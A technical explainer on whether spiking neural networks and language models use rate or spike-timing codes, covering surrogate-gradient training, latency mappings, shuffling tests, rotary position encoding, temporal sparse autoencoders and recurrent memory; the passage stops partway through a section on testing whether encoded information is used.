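Spiking neural networks are artificial networks whose units send each other spikes. Engineers build them mainly because chips designed for spikes could use much less energy than ordinary hardware. They are also the most direct test of whether learning produces a rate code or a spike-timing code, since both the number of spikes and their times can carry information. In a language model, the number of MLP neurons behind a prediction indicates how widely the model spreads information, but not which of the two codes it uses, because each activation is a single number with no spikes behind it.

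### How a spiking network learns

A spiking unit has a membrane potential, named after the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Incoming spikes raise or lower the potential, which otherwise decays towards zero. When it reaches a threshold, the unit fires and the potential drops. In the standard model that Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, describe, the potential $U$ changes from one time step to the next as

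$$U[n+1] = \beta\,U[n] + I[n] - S[n].$$

Here $I$ is the input, $S$ is 1 if the unit fires and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 1. The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the potential decays.

If $\beta$ is small, the effect of each spike fades quickly, so the unit acts as a coincidence detector, like the neuron that reads a synchrony code. If $\beta$ is close to 1, the unit adds up spikes that arrive far apart and acts more like a counter.

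Engineers normally train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This fails for spikes because a small change in a weight usually leaves a unit's spikes unchanged, so the calculated effect is zero. At the firing threshold, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The network still produces all-or-nothing spikes when it runs, but the training algorithm substitutes a smooth slope when it calculates the weight changes. Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025), in *Beyond Rate Coding*, use

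$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial U} \approx \frac{1}{(100\,|U-1|+1)^2}.$$

The surrogate gradient equals 1 at the threshold, 0.25 at a potential of 0.99 and 0.008 at 0.9, so training mostly adjusts units that barely fired or nearly fired. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes surrogate gradients as the dominant way to train spiking networks for large tasks, even though they are not the true gradients of the actual spiking network.

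Neftci and colleagues point out that the designer doesn't have to specify a code for the hidden layers (those between input and output), because any code there comes from training. However, the method works in discrete time steps, which limits the codes it can find. In *Bullet Trains*, Morrill, Pehle and Zador (2026) give the example of spikes at 2.1 and 2.7 milliseconds, which fall in the same 1-millisecond step and lose their order. Their own method calculates exact spike times. Strengthening an excitatory connection makes a unit charge faster and fire slightly earlier, so the spike time has a usable gradient even though the spike itself doesn't.

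### An activation as a spike time

*SPENSER* (2023) states the common view that the output of an ordinary artificial unit represents an average firing rate. But the same number can equally well represent a latency. Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2022), in *An Exact Mapping from ReLU Networks to Spiking Neural Networks*, showed how to convert a trained network of ReLU units into a spiking network that gives the same answers, with exactly one spike per unit. In a later version, Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2023), in *High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron*, let inactive units stay silent. An activation $x$ becomes a spike at

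$$t = t_{\max} - \tau x,$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the end of the period in which the layer may fire and $\tau$ converts activations into time. With $t_{\max} = 20$ milliseconds and $\tau = 10$ milliseconds, an activation of 0.8 becomes a spike at 12 milliseconds, 0.5 becomes a spike at 15, and 0 becomes no spike.

The next layer has to compute a weighted sum from these times. In this model, an incoming spike changes how fast the potential rises, so an earlier spike affects the potential for longer. Given inputs of 0.8 with a weight of 1 and 0.5 with a weight of −0.4, an ordinary ReLU unit without a bias would output $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

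In the spiking version, the first spike arrives at 12 milliseconds and makes the potential rise by 1 every 10 milliseconds, so it reaches 0.3 at 15 milliseconds. The second spike arrives then and slows the rise to 0.6 every 10 milliseconds, so the potential at 20 milliseconds is 0.6, which is the weighted sum. After that, it rises by 1 every 10 milliseconds, whatever the inputs were. If this layer may fire until 40 milliseconds and its threshold is 2, the unit fires at 34 milliseconds, which encodes the weighted sum as $(40 - 34)/10 = 0.6$. A weighted sum of −0.3 would bring the potential to the threshold at 43 milliseconds, after the period has ended, so the unit would stay silent, just as a ReLU outputs zero.

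The mapping works only if each layer waits until the previous one has finished. Suppose a unit's positive inputs add up to 0.8 and its negative inputs to −1.0. The correct output is zero, but if the positive inputs arrived first and the unit could fire at once, it might send an irreversible spike before the negative inputs arrived. The threshold must therefore be high enough to prevent early firing, and the firing period must be long enough for the most active unit. The final rise must also have a known, positive slope. If the slope is 1 for every unit, as in the example, the two networks have identical weights, and gradient descent on exact spike times changes those weights identically in both.

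All the layers also need compatible time windows, which is the clock problem that sceptics raise about latency codes in the brain. Stanojevic and colleagues think rough coordination between layers would be enough. After further training, their network remained more than 90 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, even when each layer had only 16 possible spike times.

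Converting an existing image classifier to a spiking network left its accuracy unchanged at 93.59 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70.48 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100. A network trained with a penalty on activity used only about 0.2 spikes per unit for each CIFAR-10 image. Almost all of the graded information in such a network must be in the spike times, because each unit's spike count can only be 0 or 1.

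An activation of 0.8 can stand for eight spikes in ten time steps or for one spike at 12 milliseconds. Nothing in an ordinary network favours either reading, so calling its activations "rates" is a convention. Under either reading, each activation is a single number, so it cannot carry one message in its rate and a separate one in its timing, as a biological spike train can.

The proof covers feedforward ReLU networks, in which information passes from each layer only to the next. Connections that skip layers were an open problem in the 2023 paper. A transformer's residual stream depends on such connections, and its attention layers multiply activations together, so the proof doesn't extend directly to language models.

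### Image networks get by on counts

Li, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient*, compared spiking and ordinary image classifiers of the same design. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the same pairs of images produce similar activity in both layers being compared. In wide networks, nearly every layer scored above 0.8. Varying the spiking network's time steps from 4 to 128 had little effect on the score. Cutting the early layers to one time step lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, while cutting the last group of layers to one step lowered it by two to four points.

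One way to test whether a spiking network uses a rate code is to shuffle the time steps, which keeps every unit's spike count but scrambles the spike times. This is a better test than similarity to an ordinary network, since the latency networks above use timing and still match ordinary ones exactly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the shuffling test on several datasets in *Advancing Training Efficiency of Deep Spiking Neural Networks through Rate-based Backpropagation*.

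| Dataset | Normal accuracy | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS (event camera) | 76.5% | 74.7% |

The first two rows use one network design with four time steps, and the others use different designs. The order of the spikes barely mattered, but these networks were trained with a method that calculates weight changes from average firing rates. The shuffling result therefore shows that a rate code is sufficient for these tasks, but not whether networks would learn one if the training method didn't rely on average rates.

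Two further results suggest that a trained spiking network would use rates. Training on rates alone gave about the same accuracy as full surrogate-gradient training (95.61 and 95.64 per cent on CIFAR-10, for example). *Towards Memory- and Time-Efficient Backpropagation for Training Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) split the surrogate gradient into a part that passes between layers and a part that passes between time steps. Dropping the part that passes between time steps hardly changed the direction of the weight updates.

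The tasks may explain this. A still image contains no timing, and Li and colleagues showed their networks the same image at every time step. Event cameras report changes in brightness as separate events, but some of the standard datasets were made by moving such a camera in front of still pictures, so they may not be a much fairer test. According to *STEMNIST* (2026), ordinary networks trained on two of these datasets with the time dimension removed reached 99.23 and 78.01 per cent, matching or beating the best spiking networks. Li and colleagues found less similarity between spiking and ordinary networks on event data, but the spiking networks received ten successive frames and the ordinary ones a single combined frame, so part of the difference may come from the input.

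### Tasks where timing matters

Yu, Sun and Goodman designed tasks in which timing is informative. In the first, ten input channels fire pairs of spikes, and the gap within each pair depends on which of two classes the sample belongs to. A network with 100 hidden units reached about 95 per cent accuracy. They then moved a growing fraction of the spikes to random times, without changing the number of spikes. A gap survives only if both of its spikes stay in place, so moving half of the spikes destroys about three quarters of the gaps. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points to about 75 per cent, which is what the spike counts alone allow in this task.

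The second task tests synchrony. Sixty input channels form three groups. Two of the groups become active and inactive together while the third does the opposite, and the network has to identify the matching pair. Total spike counts are balanced across samples, so the network can't use them to find the pair. A network with only three hidden units was almost always right. As the researchers made active and inactive periods more alike, its accuracy fell towards the chance level of one in three.

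These tasks show that networks trained with surrogate gradients can learn a timing code when the designer has put one in the data. Natural data usually contain both rate and timing information. The researchers therefore used two standard datasets of recorded speech, which represent sounds as spikes in many channels. One contains spoken digits in 20 classes, and the other 35 spoken commands. An ordinary network that receives only the number of spikes in each channel does surprisingly well on both, so high accuracy on these datasets is no evidence of a timing code.

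To remove this information, Yu, Sun and Goodman discarded a few unusually quiet recordings and kept only the channels that fired at least twice in every remaining one. For each channel, they then found the smallest spike count in any recording and randomly deleted spikes from the other recordings to match it. If a channel fired between 3 and 40 times, for example, every recording would keep 3 of its spikes. Because each channel's count is then the same in every recording, a network that only counts spikes can do no better than guess.

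| Count-free dataset | Without learned delays | With learned delays | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 23.3% | 47.9% | 5% |
| Spoken commands | 14.7% | 32.6% | about 3% |

Both types of network did far better than chance, so they must have used the spike times. A learned delay postpones all of a unit's spikes by an amount that training can adjust. For example, if one channel tends to fire 30 milliseconds before another when a particular word is spoken, delaying the first channel by 30 milliseconds makes the two spikes arrive together, and a coincidence detector can respond. *SpikingGamma* (2026) trains a small network on a simple version of this problem, in which the time gap between spikes on the left and right channels indicates where a sound came from.

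Adding delays doubled the accuracy with only one extra parameter per unit. The networks without delays had the same data and training method, so they must have failed to use timing information that was available. A finding that a spiking network does not use timing may therefore reflect its design more than its input. The scores also underestimate how much timing information speech contains, because deleting spikes at random destroys many intervals and coincidences.

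### What kind of timing the speech networks used

The count-free result doesn't show that the networks need precise spike times. If a channel fires mostly near the start of one word and near the end of another, the few spikes that remain after deletion will still tend to come early in the first word and late in the second. A network could use this coarse pattern without being sensitive to differences of a few milliseconds.

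Yu, Sun and Goodman also tested networks on digits with altered spike times. When they shifted each spike by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, accuracy stayed more than ten percentage points above what spike counts alone would give. When they shifted all the spikes in a channel together, by a random amount with the same standard deviation, accuracy fell to the level of counts alone. Shifting a whole channel preserves the intervals within it and disrupts only its timing relative to other channels, so the networks must have relied mainly on relative timing across channels.

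However, the two shifts are not equally severe. If a channel fires 16 times and each spike moves independently by about 25 milliseconds, the average spike time moves by only about $25/\sqrt{16} \approx 6$ milliseconds. Shifting the whole channel moves the average by the full 25. The comparison is good evidence that the relative timing of activity across channels matters, but the networks tolerate independent shifts of individual spikes, which suggests that much of this timing is coarse. By the standard Panzeri and colleagues apply to the brain, this could still be a temporal code, with a timescale of tens of milliseconds.

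Yu, Sun and Goodman also trained networks on the full speech data, which contains both counts and timing, and then tested them on the digits played backwards, which leaves every count unchanged. Accuracy fell below the level that counts alone would allow, especially in networks with delays. Moving some of the reversed spikes to random times improved accuracy, because it removed the misleading order. This is stronger evidence for the use of timing than the count-free scores, because these networks learned to rely on timing even though counts alone would have allowed fairly high accuracy.

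An average over many recordings can hide how this reliance varies. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, took 100 recordings of spoken commands and tried every possible way of moving one input event to a neighbouring 5-millisecond bin, which gave 725,070 altered inputs. The network had classified 84 of the original recordings correctly, and its expected accuracy after a random move was slightly higher, at 84.54 per cent.

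But in 13 of those 84 recordings, at least one 5-millisecond shift made the answer wrong, and five recordings accounted for 93 per cent of all the harmful shifts. On those 13, the network may already have been close to choosing another word. Because each test moved only one event, the experiment measures how fragile individual decisions are, but it can't measure how much the network depends on timing overall.

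### How spiking language models encode values

Language models have to represent finely graded values that can be positive or negative, and a spiking version can save energy only if it does this in a few time steps. *Rethinking the Tradeoff Between Temporal Encoding and Nonlinear Computation* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the available codes and introduces a model called Spora. The table shows how many different values each code can represent in four time steps.

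| Code | What carries the value | Values in four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Number of spikes | 5 |
| First-spike latency | Step of the first spike, or no spike | 5 |
| Rank order | Order in which several units fire | Depends on the number of units |
| Weighted spikes | Sum of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the steps with a spike | 16 |

Spora uses weighted spikes, which work like binary digits. In the simplest version, a unit with a value of 5 first compares it with 8 and stays silent. It then compares it with 4, fires and keeps the remaining 1, so it stays silent at 2 and fires at 1. The pattern, 0101, stands for $4 + 1 = 5$. A rate code would need 15 steps to represent as many values as this code does in four. For signed values, Spora uses separate spikes for positive and negative numbers, so its standard four-step version has only seven levels, from −3 to 3, multiplied by a learned scale.

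On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Spora averaged 76.6 with four steps and 78.2 with six. SpikeLM, an earlier spiking model, scored 75.4. It uses spikes that can be positive or negative but keeps some of the computationally demanding arithmetic in its attention layers. Another model, Sorbet, avoids much of that arithmetic but takes sixteen steps. These models are based on BERT, from 2018, and are small by current standards. Liu and colleagues estimate that Spora's design could reduce the energy used by the core attention calculations by 98.5 per cent, because powers of two let a chip replace multiplications with operations that use less energy.

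Weighted spikes are a spike-timing code by the definition used for brains, since 1000 and 0001 contain the same number of spikes but mean 8 and 1. But the engineers fixed these meanings before training. Spora passes decoded integers between its layers during training and converts them into spikes only when it runs afterwards. Its success is evidence that binary digits are an efficient way to write numbers on a spiking chip, but it leaves open whether a language model would learn to use timing if its code weren't fixed in advance.

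The shuffling test would also be misleading here. Shuffling Spora's time steps could turn an 8 into a 1 and would probably ruin its predictions, but only because its designers made the steps unequal. The test shows what a network learned only when training could have produced either code, as in the speech networks.

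## What serves as time in recurrent networks and language models

Spora has time steps only because its designers chose to write each number as a series of spikes. An ordinary network has no spikes, but it has other sequences that could each play the part that spike timing plays in the brain. Its layers run in a fixed order, a language model handles text as a series of tokens, and a recurrent network repeats the same step many times.

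A code can represent time, as when a network stores how long ago a word appeared, or it can use time to carry information, as when a spike at 12 milliseconds means something different from the same spike at 25. A spike-timing code must use time in the second way. A code passes this test if moving an event to a different moment, while keeping everything else the same, would change the message the reader receives.

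### Layer depth

Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, describe a recurrent network as a deep network whose layers are time steps, so a layer can be treated mathematically as a moment in time. The recurrent network differs only in using the same weights at every step, which helps it learn sequences from fewer examples.

But layer 10 always runs after layer 9 and before layer 11, whatever the text. An MLP neuron in layer 10 can't respond earlier when a text is more clearly French. Its timing never varies and so carries no information.

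A feature has more freedom than a single neuron, because several layers can write along the same direction. Suppose layer 10 adds the French direction to the residual stream for an easy text, while layer 14 adds it for a hard one. This resembles a latency code in which a longer delay means a harder text. However, the stream is a running sum of what the layers write,

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_0 + \sum_l \Delta_l,$$

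and a sum does not record the order of its terms. If the other layers write the same things in both cases, the stream after layer 14 is identical for the two texts.

Layers 11 to 14 do receive different inputs in the two cases, and one of them could write a direction that means "easy". Later layers would then read the difference from that direction rather than from a delay. The layers run in order, but any information in the timing has to become a pattern of activations before a later layer can use it.

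### Token position and rotary encoding

The order of tokens matters, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. But an attention head compares vectors, and without information about position it would give identical vectors the same score whether they were 2 or 200 tokens back. Many current language models supply this information through rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in the 2021 paper *RoFormer*.

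A head's attention to an earlier token depends on the dot product of two vectors, the query from the current token and the key from the earlier one. Rotary encoding splits the coordinates of both vectors into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Before taking the dot product, the model rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to its token's position.

Suppose a query's arrow starts at angle $\alpha$ and its token is at position $m$, while a key's arrow starts at angle $\beta$ and its token is at position $n$. If each position adds a rotation of $\theta$, this pair of coordinates contributes

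$$|q||k|\cos\big((\alpha + m\theta) - (\beta + n\theta)\big) = |q||k|\cos\big(\alpha - \beta + (m-n)\theta\big)$$

to the dot product. The positions appear only as the difference $m - n$, so moving a whole passage 1,000 tokens further into a document doesn't change the effect of rotation within the passage.

With $\theta = 30°$ and $\alpha - \beta = -60°$, the contribution is greatest when the key is two tokens back. It is just as great at 14 and 26 tokens back, because the arrow completes a turn every 12 tokens. Models therefore use many pairs that rotate at different speeds, and the slow pairs help distinguish distances at which a fast pair contributes equally. In the original scheme, the fastest pair in a head with 128 coordinates completes a turn about every 6 tokens, and the slowest about every 54,000.

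Rotary encoding is much like a phase code. Both represent information as an angle that repeats after a full cycle, and both need a shared reference. In rotary encoding, that reference comes from rotating queries and keys at the same speed.

In phase precession, the angle depends on the rat's location, which is what the place cell represents, whereas the angle in rotary encoding depends only on the token's position in the text. A model can learn the starting angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but it can't shift a token's position to convey something else. The attention head also uses the rotation only to calculate attention, and does not rotate the information it then copies into the residual stream.

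Bose (2026), in *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*, gives a more general reason why position labels are not a temporal code. Bose compares them to timestamps written on envelopes, whereas in a temporal code the message is the order in which the envelopes arrive. Moving an event in time, as in the imagined test, does not change the message in a transformer, which can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. If a chip computed the tokens in a scrambled order but kept every label and the rule about which tokens each one may attend to, the output would be the same, whereas scrambling the arrival of spikes in Thorpe's order code would destroy the message.

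Bose also argues that ordinary vectors discard useful information about order, but the evidence for this is weaker. The paper's example is a robotic finger that touches a smooth surface, a curve and an edge, and records each contact as a vector of three numbers:

$$(0.9, 0.2, 0.1),\quad (0.2, 0.8, 0.2),\quad (0.1, 0.2, 0.9).$$

Adding the vectors gives (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) for either direction of travel. In a synthetic test on objects that differed only in the arrangement of their parts, spike order gave 100 per cent accuracy, while adding vectors gave 51.2 per cent, which is about chance.

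But a plain sum is the same whatever order the vectors come in. Multiplying each vector by its position in the sequence (1, 2 or 3) before adding gives (1.6, 2.4, 3.2) in one direction and (3.2, 2.4, 1.6) in the other. A position label can carry the same information about order as a temporal code, though it is not a temporal code itself. A researcher can therefore look for that information in a transformer with a linear probe, without recording when the hardware computed anything.

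### Slow and fast features across tokens

The activations at successive tokens still form a series, and researchers can study how quickly its parts change. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested how well a weighted sum of earlier tokens' activation vectors could reproduce the current token's vector. With 500 tokens of context, the sum explained up to 80 per cent of the variance.

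Some overlap would occur by chance. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of a random vector. Most of the rest presumably reflects continuity in the text, since the topic, speaker and style usually stay the same from one token to the next. Lubana and colleagues also found that activations occupied more dimensions later in a text.

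A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately, so shuffling the tokens' activation vectors would not change its training loss. Lubana and colleagues showed that this amounts to assuming that features at different tokens are independent and that the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout a text.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into two parts:

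$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{predictable}} + \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{novel}}.$$

An attention layer builds the predictable part of each activation from earlier tokens, using the current token to weight them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then encodes the remainder. On web text, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as the best standard SAE in the comparison.

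Lubana and colleagues split the activations by timescale, into slow and fast fluctuations of equal energy. They then measured how similar each kind of code was to each half, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Clustering a story's tokens by the predictable part grouped them by event, while clustering them with standard SAEs mostly grouped them by word. In conversations, the predictable part separated the user's text from the assistant's. It also handled sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, better than standard SAEs did.

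In the most informative test, the researchers gave the model a list of words produced by a random walk on a hidden graph, so that only the context showed which words were neighbours. They then replaced the last word's representation with another word's. Replacing the predictable part changed the model's predictions as the graph required for four of nine words. No other code they tested allowed such edits.

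The predictable part accounts for about 80 per cent of the reconstruction's size on web text, but by itself it explains only 17 per cent of the variance. The novel part alone explains 66 per cent. Much of the predictable part therefore seems to be a large, slowly changing offset. It is also not sparse, so it doesn't provide a short list of features for researchers to label. In a late layer of a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated, perhaps because the model was discarding context that wasn't useful for predicting the next token.

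*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sparse list of features but changes how the autoencoder learns them. The Temporal SAE reserves 20 per cent of its features for information that should persist. An extra training term pushes these features to be similar at adjacent tokens of one text and different across texts. The other features describe what is left, such as grammar and the particular word.

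Temporal SAEs are trained without labels for meaning, but probes on their features were much better than probes on standard SAE features at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. They were little or no worse at identifying parts of speech. In Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance in activations, compared with 75 and 76 per cent for two standard types.

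Bhalla and colleagues also measured the largest jump in each active feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.10 for the reserved features and 0.15 for the others. Across all features it was 0.13, about the same as in standard SAEs, so the method separates slow features from fast ones without making the whole code smoother. Smoothness is weak evidence because the training rewards it directly, and the probing results are stronger evidence.

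The slow features also revealed that human raters in a dataset about harmful requests had tended to reject longer answers, because they preferred a short irrelevant reply to a detailed harmful one. When the researchers used the features to steer a model's writing, the text stayed more coherent for a given change in content. The choice of timescale involves a trade-off. In a smaller model, pairing each token with a random one from the previous 25 or so, instead of its neighbour, raised accuracy at identifying which question a token came from by 0.11 but lowered accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 0.10.

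Both methods use how long information lasts, and neither requires the exact timing of an activation to carry information. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) takes the comparison with brain recordings further. Ugail and Howard recorded 128 activations while GPT-2-medium, a small and old model, generated 256 tokens. They filtered each activation's series to keep oscillations with periods of about 7 to 20 tokens, then measured how closely these stayed in phase.

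An index combining changes in this synchrony with longer-range correlations was higher for reasoning prompts than for repetitive or very random text. Ugail and Howard caution that token time has no direct physiological counterpart. Their filter would also extract waves with a phase even from random fluctuations. The index may usefully describe the model's activity, but it doesn't show that the model has oscillations or that any layer uses their phase.

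### Remembering inputs in a recurrent state

A transformer can attend to the vectors it has stored for earlier tokens, but a basic recurrent network has to keep everything it needs from the past in one state vector. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when this vector has too few dimensions.

In the simplest case, the new state is a matrix times the old state plus the new input $x_t$ times a vector $\mathbf{w}$. Applying this rule repeatedly gives

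$$\mathbf{h}_t = \sum_{s \geq 0} W^s\mathbf{w}\,x_{t-s}.$$

An input that arrived $s$ steps ago lies along the direction $W^s\mathbf{w}$. This direction changes as the input ages, so the state represents both what the input was and when it arrived. Sharma and colleagues call the overlap of these directions temporal superposition.

They trained networks to repeat each input after a delay of $k$ steps. Such a network needs $k + 1$ directions for one input feature, one for each age from 0 to $k$, but only the direction for age $k$ should affect the output. For example, suppose a two-dimensional state rotates by 90 degrees and shrinks to 0.7 of its length at every step. With a delay of three steps, the readout points along the direction that an input has at age 3. The table shows one input at each age, scaled so that its length at age 3 is 1.

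| Age (steps) | Length | Angle from readout | Reading | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 180° | −2.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 180° | −0.49 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0° | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The ReLU sets the large negative reading at age 1 to zero. Half of the plane gives negative readings, so the network can keep inputs there until it uses them. Sharma and colleagues compare this with networks trained to prepare movements, which keep preparatory activity in directions that do not affect the output.

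The arrangement works only if inputs are rare. If a second input arrives two steps after the first, it is at age 1 when the network is due to repeat the first. The readings then sum to $1.00 - 2.04 = -1.04$, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network fails to repeat the first input. In networks with a linear update and a ReLU readout, the relevant directions spread over about 270 degrees when inputs were rare, as in the example, but stayed within about 90 degrees when inputs were frequent. The change between the two arrangements was abrupt.

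The example also produces a faint echo at age 7, because a linear update can only shrink old inputs gradually. A network with a ReLU in its update can erase them abruptly by moving them to negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero at the next step.

Sharma and colleagues then gave five input features of differing importance to a network with a two-dimensional state. The number of features the network kept depended on the delay.

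| Delay (steps) | Features kept | Directions per feature | Total directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

With no delay, the five directions formed the same pentagon as in ordinary superposition. With longer delays, the network dropped the less important features completely, since storing a feature for only part of the delay doesn't help. The total never exceeded six directions, and keeping a second feature at a delay of three steps would have required eight.

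These results come from small networks that only had to repeat independent inputs. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs may not be rare enough in time. In networks with 100 units and 75 features, they found the predicted arrangement in the best-performing models, so training may not always produce it. They also consider memory a smaller problem for transformers, which don't have to compress the past into one state. The results should apply more directly to language models with recurrent layers.

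Other studies have found similar separations. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) examined networks that compare the current object with one from several steps earlier. Its results support the view that each remembered object moves between subspaces as the memory ages, rather than staying in a fixed slot. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) found that recurrent networks represent elapsed time and other information, such as a decision, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. But Sharma and colleagues note that networks trained with unpredictable delays tend to hold their activity steady, so a network's state need not change as a memory ages.

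In a recurrent network, an input's arrival time carries information, because the same input one step later leaves the network in a different state. The network encodes the arrival time as a direction in its state space, much as the auditory cortex encodes the order of sounds as a pattern of active neurons. A decoder with access to the whole state can read the arrival time from a single snapshot.

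### Correlations over time as the representation

The Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) built at Sakana AI, computes its output from its units' activity over time rather than at a single moment. Given a still image or a maze, it runs for a series of internal steps that do not correspond to anything in the input. At each step, a shared network mixes the units' activations with information from the input. Each unit then computes its next activation by passing its recent inputs, typically the last 10 to 100, through its own small network.

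The model stores every unit's activations and measures how strongly pairs of units are active together. For units $i$ and $j$ with activations $z_i^\tau$ and $z_j^\tau$ at step $\tau$, the synchronisation after $t$ steps is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} e^{-r_{ij}(t-\tau)}\,z_i^\tau z_j^\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} e^{-r_{ij}(t-\tau)}}}.$$

The learned number $r_{ij}$ sets how quickly older steps lose influence. One weighted sum of these values for selected pairs gives the model's answer, and a second directs its attention to parts of the input.

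Suppose units A and B both have activations 1, 0, 1, 0 over four steps, while unit C has 0, 1, 0, 1. All three have the same average, so a readout of average activations could not distinguish B from C. A readout of synchronisation can, because with $r_{ij} = 0$ the synchronisation of A and B is 1 and that of A and C is 0. The timing of activations therefore carries information by design, as in a synchrony code.

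This is a limited timing code, however. If $r_{ij}$ is zero, reordering the steps in the same way for every unit leaves $S_{ij}$ unchanged, so the readout depends on which activations coincide, not on which came first. Only 3 of 8,196 pairs learned a meaningful decay in the model trained on ImageNet photographs, and about 3 per cent did in the model trained on mazes. The order of the steps still matters to the computation, because each step depends on earlier ones.

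The measure also includes average activity. Without decay, the sum in the numerator is

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} z_i^\tau z_j^\tau = t\,(\bar{z}_i\bar{z}_j + c_{ij}),$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ and $\bar{z}_j$ are the units' averages and $c_{ij}$ is the covariance of their activations over the steps. Two units with constant activations of 2 and 3 have a sum of 24 after four steps, although nothing about their timing varies. Part of what Darlow and colleagues call synchronisation is therefore closer to a product of two rates. Shuffling the steps separately for each unit before the final readout would preserve the averages and disrupt the covariances, so the resulting loss of accuracy would show how much the answer depends on coincidence.

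The model's first guess on ImageNet was right 72.47 per cent of the time. Darlow and colleagues acknowledge that this is not competitive, but their aim was to show that the approach works. They had first tried reading the units' activations at a single step, but oscillations in them made the results unstable.

*Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) added a long-term memory to the original model, and a small transformer updates it together with the record of recent activity. The original model recalled exact sequences poorly. Its mean squared error in reproducing 100 random vectors was 0.31, compared with less than 0.05 for the new version. The original's poor recall makes sense, because a running total of correlations summarises the past without preserving each item.

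| Model | Mazes solved | ImageNet-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 2.1% | 89.6% |
| Continuous Thought Machine | 37.4% | 89.4% |
| Continuous Memory Machine | 61.6% | 89.7% |

On ImageNet-100, a smaller set of photographs, the design made almost no difference. All the models received features from the same pretrained image network, which may account for most of their performance. The maze results look much better, but each figure is an average of only three training runs. The standard deviations were 38.7 percentage points for the original and 35.0 for its successor, so the successor's improvement over the original is uncertain.

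Long-term memory may not explain the improvement either. In the mazes, the part of the transformer that updates recent activity directed all its attention to an empty placeholder, so it read nothing from the long-term store. Regan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the transformer's other layers. When they replaced the core of the original design with a standard recurrent network, accuracy fell to 2.1 per cent. The core clearly matters for this task, but the replacement changed several parts at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of synchronisation.

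The Continuous Thought Machine shows that gradient descent can train a network to solve problems using correlations between activation histories as its representation. Its readout computes these correlations by design, so it gives no evidence that ordinary transformers do the same. A transformer could in principle compute something similar across tokens. A gated MLP neuron can multiply two signals, each a weighted sum of its inputs, at each token, and an attention head in a later layer can average the products over earlier tokens. To show that a language model does this, researchers would have to find such a circuit and test whether its output depends on the two signals occurring at the same tokens.

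## Whether encoded information is used, and how to test it

Any code needs a test of whether its information is used, because a decoder can recover information that the rest of the system ignores. Suppose a unit in a language model outputs 1 when a text is French and 0 otherwise, but every later layer gives that unit a weight of zero. A linear probe on the unit would detect French perfectly, even though the unit has no effect on the model's output. Neuroscientists face the same problem with far less access to the system, and their main approach is to compare errors in neural activity with errors in behaviour.

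### Correct encoding and correct choices

If an animal bases a decision on certain spikes, it should be right more often on trials when those spikes indicate the right stimulus. Panzeri and colleagues measure this link with intersection information, the part of the encoded information about a stimulus that also informs the animal's choice.

Suppose a rat touches a surface on each of 200 trials and reports whether it is rough or smooth. The rat is right on 160 trials. One decoder uses the times of spikes from the rat's neurons, another uses the number of spikes, and each decoder is also right on 160 trials.

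| | Rat right | Rat wrong | Rat's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike times indicate the right surface | 144 | 16 | 90% |
| Spike times indicate the wrong surface | 16 | 24 | 40% |
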